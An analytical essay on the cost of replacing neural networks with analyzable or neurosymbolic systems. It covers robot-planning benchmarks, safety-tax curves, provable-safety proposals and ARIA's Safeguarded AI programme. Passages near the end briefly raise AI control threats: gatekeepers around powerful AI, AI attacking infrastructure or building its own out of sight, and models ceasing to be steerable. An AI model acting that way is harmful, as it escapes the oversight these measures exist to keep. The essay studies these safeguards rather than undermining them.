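The smallest mixed system beat the largest direct Qwen model by 32 points in VirtualHome and 63 in ALFWorld. Its lead over Gemini-3-Flash in VirtualHome was not statistically significant. Gemini-3-Flash is also a fast, inexpensive model, so the test doesn't measure the gap to the strongest networks of 2026.

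The mixed system had help that the direct models lacked. It received an action model for each simulator and took its goals from the benchmark's formal annotations, so it never had to translate an English request. The simulators also carry out actions such as "open the fridge" themselves, which leaves the controller untested. The system follows its plan to the end without checking the scene again. That works in a simulator where nothing else moves, but it could fail in a real kitchen, where somebody might move an object the system needs.

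The harder tasks required both search and a block on forbidden actions. With the 27-billion-weight model in ALFWorld, blocking alone solved 32.3 per cent of tasks and search alone 29.2 per cent, but together they solved 95.5 per cent. The baselines don't include an ordinary planner working from the same facts and action model. Successful plans in ALFWorld averaged only eight actions, so a planner such as Fast Downward might well have found them without a language model. The results are therefore good evidence for writing down facts and actions, but weak evidence for using a language model to plan.

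Albinhassan and colleagues traced each failure to its earliest cause and found that perception caused every failure in VirtualHome and about four in five in ALFWorld. Typically the vision model missed a small object, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop, so the planner worked from a description that omitted it.

### A puzzle that measured training energy

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on the Towers of Hanoi, in which a simulated robot arm moves a stack of blocks one at a time without putting a larger block on a smaller one. The mixed system completed the three-block puzzle in 95 per cent of attempts, against 34 per cent for the better of two versions of a VLA called pi-0. With four blocks, which neither system had practised as a complete puzzle, the mixed system succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts and the VLAs never did.

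The task takes at least seven moves with three blocks and at least 15 with four. If every move is equally likely to succeed, a 34 per cent success rate over seven moves implies about 86 per cent per move, while a 95 per cent success rate implies about 99 per cent per move. At 86 per cent per move, a robot would complete 15 moves only about 10 per cent of the time. On long tasks, a moderate difference in reliability per move therefore becomes a very large difference in success rate.

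Training the VLA used nearly 100 times as much energy as training the mixed system. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* reports that training took 34 minutes for the mixed system and more than a day and a half for the VLA. These figures exclude the VLA's original training, which its developers did once and which serves many other tasks.

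The mixed system inferred its action model from 50 demonstrations of simple stacking instead of using a handwritten one, although people had labelled how the demonstrations connected. The VLA learned from 300 demonstrations without these labels, and half of its demonstrations showed complete puzzles.

The result is weaker evidence about planning than it seems. One version of the VLA received a perfect plan, one step at a time, and still never finished the four-block puzzle, so the failure must have been in perception or movement. The mixed system used a detector and controllers trained specifically for these blocks, which probably explains part of its lead. The VLA may also have been a weak baseline, because Duggan and colleagues kept a default training setting meant for data in a different format, though they report that turning it off did not change the overall pattern.

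### Using the network only for grasping

SkipVLA instead uses a motion planner, which calculates a path around obstacles, to move the arm through open space. The VLA takes over only to grasp or release an object. The planner works with geometry and doesn't reason about goals or the order of steps. A small network uses the VLA's internal signals to pick the object to approach.

Agrawal and colleagues tested SkipVLA on a real robot arm with two VLAs, pi-0.5 and MolmoAct2, running each version 20 times per task. In the table, the first number is for the VLA alone and the second is for SkipVLA.

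| Task | VLA | Successes out of 20 | Average time (seconds) | Average energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one block in a box | pi-0.5 | 20 → 20 | 19.8 → 14.1 | 835 → 578 |
| Put one block in a box | MolmoAct2 | 18 → 19 | 46.6 → 18.8 | 1,877 → 712 |
| Put two blocks in a box | pi-0.5 | 18 → 20 | 41.8 → 25.5 | 1,727 → 1,051 |
| Put two blocks in a box | MolmoAct2 | 18 → 20 | 76.0 → 41.7 | 3,237 → 1,562 |
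| Stack three blocks | pi-0.5 | 14 → 17 | 47.6 → 36.1 | 1,976 → 1,631 |
| Stack three blocks | MolmoAct2 | 9 → 11 | 87.1 → 58.1 | 3,830 → 2,167 |

Averaged over the three tasks, energy per trial fell by 52.4 per cent with MolmoAct2 and 29.1 per cent with pi-0.5. These figures cover only successful trials and include the energy used by the robot's onboard computer but not its motors. Each VLA gained five successes in 60 trials, which could be due to chance.

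In simulation, the planner improved success only where the network was weak. On ten simple tasks, it raised the success rate of SmolVLA, a small VLA, from 39 per cent to between 77 and 82 per cent, depending on the motion planner. The larger pi-0.5 already solved 99.0 per cent and stayed at about 99. For a strong network on these tasks, the benefit is therefore speed, but this also depends on the motion planner. One of the two tested made pi-0.5 slower on longer tasks.

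The alignment tax here is negative by Leike's measure, but SkipVLA makes only part of the system analyzable. An engineer can check that a path avoids every obstacle the cameras have mapped, but if the small network picks the wrong block, the arm will still go to it.

### A plan as a training aid

The system in *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plans without search, using a fixed grammar with seven verbs to split an instruction such as "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" into picking up, placing and closing. The VLA receives the current step along with the full instruction. The system moves to the next step only when a trained classifier classifies the current one as finished and, for steps that involve grasping, a written rule is also met. For picking up, the rule requires the gripper to be closed with its fingers still apart, which means something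 is between them.

On a real robot arm, NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, compared with 40 for the same underlying network without these additions. Most of the benefit seems to come from training. The complete system solved 40.6 per cent of long simulated tasks, compared with 38.0 per cent without the step-by-step plan at run time and 28.2 per cent without trial-and-error practice. Splitting demonstrations into steps also helps the network learn, because it can learn a step such as "pick up the bowl" from examples in many different tasks.

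The gripper rule is easy to check but establishes very little, since it doesn't distinguish between holding the salt and holding the sugar. Zhu and colleagues call each change of step "certified", but in their simulator only 68.2 per cent of these changes matched a step that the robot had completed by then or completed soon afterwards. Without the rule, the figure was 23.2 per cent.

A controller can also keep acting when its instruction makes no sense. Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, trained pi-0.5 to put instruments into a container highlighted in the camera image. With the highlight, the robot chose the right container in all ten trials. When they removed the highlight but still asked for the "highlighted" container, the robot chose one anyway and was wrong in five of ten trials. They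 have not yet tested the complete system, in which a written graph of steps would direct the network.

### Near-perfect scores without a planner

Purely neural systems have almost reached the maximum score on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. In *Price the Action Chunks*, Zou, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on one demonstration per task, then had it practise by trial and error. The model averaged 99.0 per cent, close to the 99.2 per cent reached by an earlier neural method. NS-VLA scored 76.5 per cent.

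In one of Zou and colleagues' tests, the VLA trained on about 32,000 attempts (63 rounds of 512) for a group of ten tasks, while NS-VLA had 640 attempts for a group of the same size, plus five demonstrations per task. Written structure can replace some training attempts, but a developer with a good simulator can easily run more. On a real robot, where practice is slow, the method in *Price the Action Chunks* averaged 61.25 per cent on two tasks, putting a remote control into a box and sorting fruit from vegetables.

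Written steps also do little to help a robot handle unfamiliar images. LIBERO-Plus repeats the LIBERO tasks with changes such as different lighting and camera positions. With these changes, NS-VLA's score fell by 24.7 points to 51.8 per cent, and its underlying network's score fell by 25.8 points to 45.4 per cent.

All of the mixed systems described here handle separate, mostly rigid objects. An action model can list what changes when a robot picks up a mug, but not when it tugs at a shirt, because the result depends on every fold. In a cluttered drawer, pulling out one object shifts the others. A domain file also has no name for an object its author didn't expect. None of these systems has an action model for such cases, whereas a VLA can at least attempt them after demonstrations. As with language, the more analyzable systems therefore handle a narrower range of tasks.

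### The facts under the plan

An inspector can prove that a mixed system's plan reaches its goal if the starting facts are right, the action model is correct and every movement succeeds. Albinhassan and colleagues attach similar conditions to their guarantee. Nobody can currently prove that the starting facts are right, partly because the vision models are so large. The smallest one in their test has 4 billion weights, about 29 times as many as the largest network in the verification competition. Specifying a fork in pixels is also as hard as specifying a pedestrian.

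If a plan depends on ten facts and the network gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, all ten will be right only about 90 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A better planner can't raise that figure.

After a failure, an engineer can compare the written facts with the camera images, find the missing fork and improve that part of the system, which is much harder with a single VLA. A designer can also make the robot more cautious. The household system settles on one description of the room, but with a probabilistic program such as 3DNEL, the action model could require a closer look into the bowl whenever the program's estimate is uncertain. The robot would find more spoons this way, but the answer would still come from a network that nobody has verified.

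## What switching would cost

A developer deciding whether to switch needs to know how much of its current system's work an analyzable system could do, and how well. For example, a mixed robot can load a dishwasher better than a purely neural one but still be a poor replacement, because the neural robot also folds shirts and nobody has written an action model for that.

### Retained capability

The developer can list the types of work its neural network does and estimate each type's share of the total, *w*. For each type, the developer divides the analyzable system's score by the network's to get a relative score, *s*, which is zero if the system can't attempt the work. The retained capability is the sum of *w* × *s* over all types.

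Suppose the analyzable system can attempt 20 per cent of the work and scores 0.95 times as well as the network there:

| Change (all figures illustrative) | Share it can attempt | Relative score | Retained capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.95 | 19% |
| Match the network's score | 20% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Double the scope | 40% | 0.95 | 38% |

Closing the performance gap completely adds one point, while doubling the scope adds 19. Research that raises a planner's score on problems it can already read helps people who have such problems, but does little to help it replace a language model.

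The answer also depends on who is switching. A logistics firm's work might be 60 per cent scheduling, 30 per cent forecasting from tables and 10 per cent answering emails. If the analyzable system scores 1.1 times as well as the network on scheduling, 0.95 times as well on forecasting and zero on emails, the firm retains 0.66 + 0.285, or about 95 per cent, of the network's performance. A chatbot company with the same tools might have 90 per cent of its work in conversation and 5 per cent each in scheduling and forecasting. If the system also scores zero on conversation, the company retains about 10 per cent. Both estimates are probably too high, because the formula treats jobs as separate. A system that can't read emails also can't make a schedule that depends on what a customer wrote in one.

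A developer doesn't have to replace everything. One that uses the analyzable system for its 20 per cent and keeps the network for the rest retains 99 per cent. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* takes a similar view of safety measures in general, since companies already use different models for different tasks, but concedes that this fails if the risk is spread widely. Analyzable systems may be unable to do the riskiest work. A company can give its delivery schedule to a planner, but an agent that writes software and has internet access is probably more dangerous, and no analyzable system can take over its job.

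### Models, training and delay

The formula leaves out what the developer spends on the switch, starting with writing the world models and specifications. If an expert charges $40,000 for a domain file (an invented price) and the planner saves 40 cents per problem, roughly what o1-preview cost in the 2024 tests, the company breaks even after 100,000 problems. That would take about four days at 1,000 problems an hour, but 274 years at one problem a day.

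Engineers also have to learn the new methods. Teaching 200 engineers for three months would take 50 person-years, twice as much as the whole seL4 project. Some work, such as designing inference for a new kind of probabilistic program, would still need specialists. There seem to be no published figures for retraining a company that builds neural networks, perhaps because no large one has tried to switch.

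The biggest drawback of switching may be delay. If the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as The Information has reported, it grows about tenfold in a year. A developer that spent a year switching would have to compare its new system with networks that handle tasks ten times as long, and every relative score behind its decision to switch would be out of date.

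### A tax that changes with capability

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) describes the safety tax as a curve. For each level of a technology's capability, C, he asks what level of safety, S, would avert the danger. He measures both by the money or labour needed to reach them, and defines the tax as the ratio of S to C. If developers have spent $100 million on capability and need $10 million of safety work, the tax is 10 per cent.

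The curve's shape depends on the problem. Fire-resistant materials work in much larger buildings than the ones people first used them in, so the tax for fire safety stays low. Computer security needs continual work because new software brings new ways to attack it. Cotton-Barratt expects most technologies to start with a low tax, since weak ones do little harm. The tax then peaks while much of the safety research is unfinished, and later settles at a long-run level. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether people coordinate, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and how high the long-run level is. For AI, he expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

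| Stage (all figures invented) | Spent on capability | Safety spending needed | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| Peak | $100 billion | $80 billion | 80% |
| Maturity | $1 trillion | $100 billion | 10% |

A team measuring this tax today would correctly report 5 per cent, but a government that relied on that figure would be unprepared if the tax later rose to 80 per cent.

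The gap between analyzable systems and networks can change even if the analyzable systems stay the same. Planners didn't get worse between 2024 and 2026, but language models caught up with them. Retained capability can also fall because networks improve. If a system does 20 units of work while the network does 100, it retains 20 per cent of the network's capability. Once the network can do 200, the same system retains 10 per cent. The falling price of proofs, however, favors analyzable systems, since agents now write proofs for a few thousand dollars that once took experts years.

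Cotton-Barratt adds that earlier safety investment may lose value if progress starts coming from a different kind of technology. A verifier built for today's network designs is much more exposed to that risk than a specification of what a power grid must never do, because the specification doesn't mention the controller's design.

### Is the gap due to money?

Some supporters of analyzable approaches blame the gap with neural networks on decades of unequal investment. Russell implies this when he complains that the industry is stuck in a paradigm. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has a £59 million programme on safety guarantees for AI. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's introduction, states that very little research effort has gone into approaches that give quantitative guarantees. If unequal investment is the main reason for the gap,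 more funding for analyzable approaches should close it.

The opposing explanation is that hand-built systems fall behind however much anyone spends on them. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws this conclusion from 70 years of AI research. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, general methods that can use more of it win in the end. Building researchers' own knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress levels off, and the added complexity makes it harder to benefit from more computing. In a 1970s DARPA speech recognition contest, for example, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In Go, researchers spent enormous effort on the special features of the game, and all of it proved irrelevant once programs combined search and learning at scale.

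Sutton's argument supports symbolic methods more than people often assume. He names search as one of two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows. His first example is the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Planners and theorem provers also search. The argument counts against their hand-written parts, such as domain files and simulators, but a language model can now write some of those.

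But searches differ in how much they gain from more computing. With 34 operations, each extra step in a program multiplies the number of possible programs by 34, so ten times as much computing lets the search cover programs only about two-thirds of a step longer. Learning has a large advantage here. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives much the same reason as Russell, which is that training can improve a network a little at a time, while a search over ordinary programs can't make gradual improvements.

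The history fits both explanations, because success attracts funding and often depends on it. Sutton also chose fields where general methods had already won, and he gives no measurements of progress per unit of effort. Such measurements would help settle the dispute if they accounted for early progress being easier.

Suppose neural researchers halve an error rate from 40 to 20 per cent while their cumulative effort grows from 100 to 10,000 person-years. That is 6.6 doublings, each of which cuts the error by about a tenth. If a rival analyzable method goes from 40 to 32.4 per cent as its effort grows from 10 to 40 person-years, it also gains a tenth per doubling, and the gap is plausibly due to investment. If it only reaches 39 per cent, more money would probably be wasted. (All these figures are invented.)

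Researchers could also give both kinds of system ten times as much computing, then ten times more, and compare how their performance changes. HAGeo, the geometry program without a network, solved about 9 per cent more problems when it had four times as many attempts. Researchers would have to run a neural system on the same problems with the same increases to interpret that gain.

On current evidence, underinvestment is a more convincing explanation for why analyzable approaches lag in some fields than in others. Few people work on probabilistic programs for finding objects, and those programs trail neural networks by only several points. But Cyc took well over 1,000 person-years and did not produce a general language system. Underfunding alone is therefore a weak explanation for the gap in language, and most of the tasks that analyzable approaches don't cover are language tasks.

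### Whether guarantees justify the price

Tegmark and Omohundro think a safe system would be worth a very high cost. They put the world's annual output at $105 trillion and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion, or $50 trillion. In their plan, AI discovers algorithms and turns them into software that carries its own proof, and chips run only that software, much as in Russell's proposal. They expect that the deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of neural networks look too messy to verify.

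They also expect that switching would not reduce performance. They argue that networks are better at learning, but that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software can run it just as efficiently. Tegmark has described a small demonstration in which an automated method analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code that does the same. His team then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

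The code for addition was easy to specify and prove correct because addition has a short algorithm, but recognising a pedestrian may not have one. An engineer can always write out a network's billions of multiplications as a program, but that program is as hard to understand as the network. The claim that no performance is lost therefore depends on whether large networks contain compact algorithms that someone can extract. If the contents of minds are as endlessly complex as Sutton believes, many large networks don't. Tegmark and Omohundro also acknowledge a timing problem, since a system able to explain all of its own knowledge as code may have to be as capable as the AI they want to make safe, so they hope that a second AI can study the first one's weights.

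Their main argument for proofs starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of assumptions can be proved from them. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find a way to do it. This works for a fully described computer. For a machine in the physical world, a missing proof shows only that the property fails in some world that fits the written assumptions. That may not be our world, and the proof may be missing only because the assumptions are too weak.

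Dickson doubts that anyone can write strong enough assumptions. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he uses the Perseverance rover to show what proofs currently cover. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the rover's software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

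Dickson finds biology much harder. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that make DNA only if it is provably safe. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell. A body has about 36 trillion cells, so even if they were all that simple, simulating one year would take nearly 10¹⁸ times as much work. The simulation would also need a detailed scan of a body, and scientists at Google needed years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a brain. Even with a finished proof, a buyer would have to inspect the physical machine to know that it matches the one in the proof.

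In a reply that appears with Dickson's post, a critic calls parts of this argument a straw man. One of the proposals was a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but not a simulated body. The objection is correct, but the guarantee covers less, because a new virus won't be on the list.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answers that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, and that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter. Another commenter disputes how useful that theory is. Engineers rely on separate approximations for fluids, semiconductors and so on, most of them based on experiments, and nobody has derived how water freezes from the basic theory alone. A proof that starts from the laws of physics would have to fill those gaps.

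The most persuasive counter-reply concerns software alone. A programmer can prove that her program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but she would need a model of every system the program might reach to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. Omohundro then describes his aim more narrowly, as protecting infrastructure against attack by AI, and agrees that an AI that builds its own infrastructure out of sight could be a huge problem.

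Theoretical results give little support to either side here. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof, from work still in progress, that even simplified versions of the problem of having a system verify the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. But classical planning is at least as hard in the worst case, and planners still solve many large problems in seconds.

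Dickson is right about broad promises such as "this machine will never harm anyone", but the replies hold up where people have built the environment themselves, as with software, chips and encryption. Analyzable systems already do well there, so the guarantees do little to widen their scope. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified tools but calls it "uncompetitive" to build them instead of generally capable AI. Tegmark would change the competition by making it illegal to deploy artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, so every developer under that law would bear the same burden.

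### ARIA changes course

ARIA had planned to pay for part of the switch. Its programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. One part would build mathematical tools, another would develop machine learning that could use them, and a third would apply the results in areas such as energy networks. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's call for proposals of 25 June, offered £18 million for the machine learning, nearly a third of the budget. All of it would go to one British non-profit, which also had to raise at least £3.6 million elsewhere. ARIA wanted founders who would develop an alternative path to safe and transformative AI during 2026 and 2027.

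ARIA never made the award. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would arrive "by default", and that ARIA would more likely than not have picked no team. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive soon agreed. Dalrymple says this happened close to the application deadline of 1 October, so ARIA probably made the decision some weeks before explaining it.

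Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, moved the £18 million to the verification tools, as she describes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026. She argues that AI agents produce software far faster than anyone can check it, and that the effort of proving software correct has always risen steeply with its size. Existing proof tools were made for people, so the programme wants tools that let many agents work on the same proof in parallel and that store a theorem only if it has a valid proof. It is also paying for better ways for people to examine specifications, because trust in the software will depend mostly on these once agents write the proofs.

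The thesis gives a second reason for the change. The programme had hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann now thinks timely agreement is less likely. The programme has therefore turned to protecting society's systems, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, while a separate team tries to break it.

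The change is good evidence that one part of the tax has fallen. ARIA no longer expects to fund special machine learning to produce proofs, and the verified xv6 kernel suggests this was a reasonable bet. But easier proofs reduce the work of building network-written systems, not the work of doing without networks. The people who planned to fund an alternative to AI companies' models now rely on those companies. Dalrymple even hopes those companies will use the open-source tools to train their next models, which would make the networks more capable too.

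How much this dependence matters for safety varies with the task. A team doesn't have to trust an agent that only writes proofs, because the proof checker verifies them. But the xv6 project found that a team does have to check any specification an agent helps to write. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't, ARIA's teams will still be able to check the proofs they already have, but they may have to write new ones by hand, as slowly as seL4's developers did.
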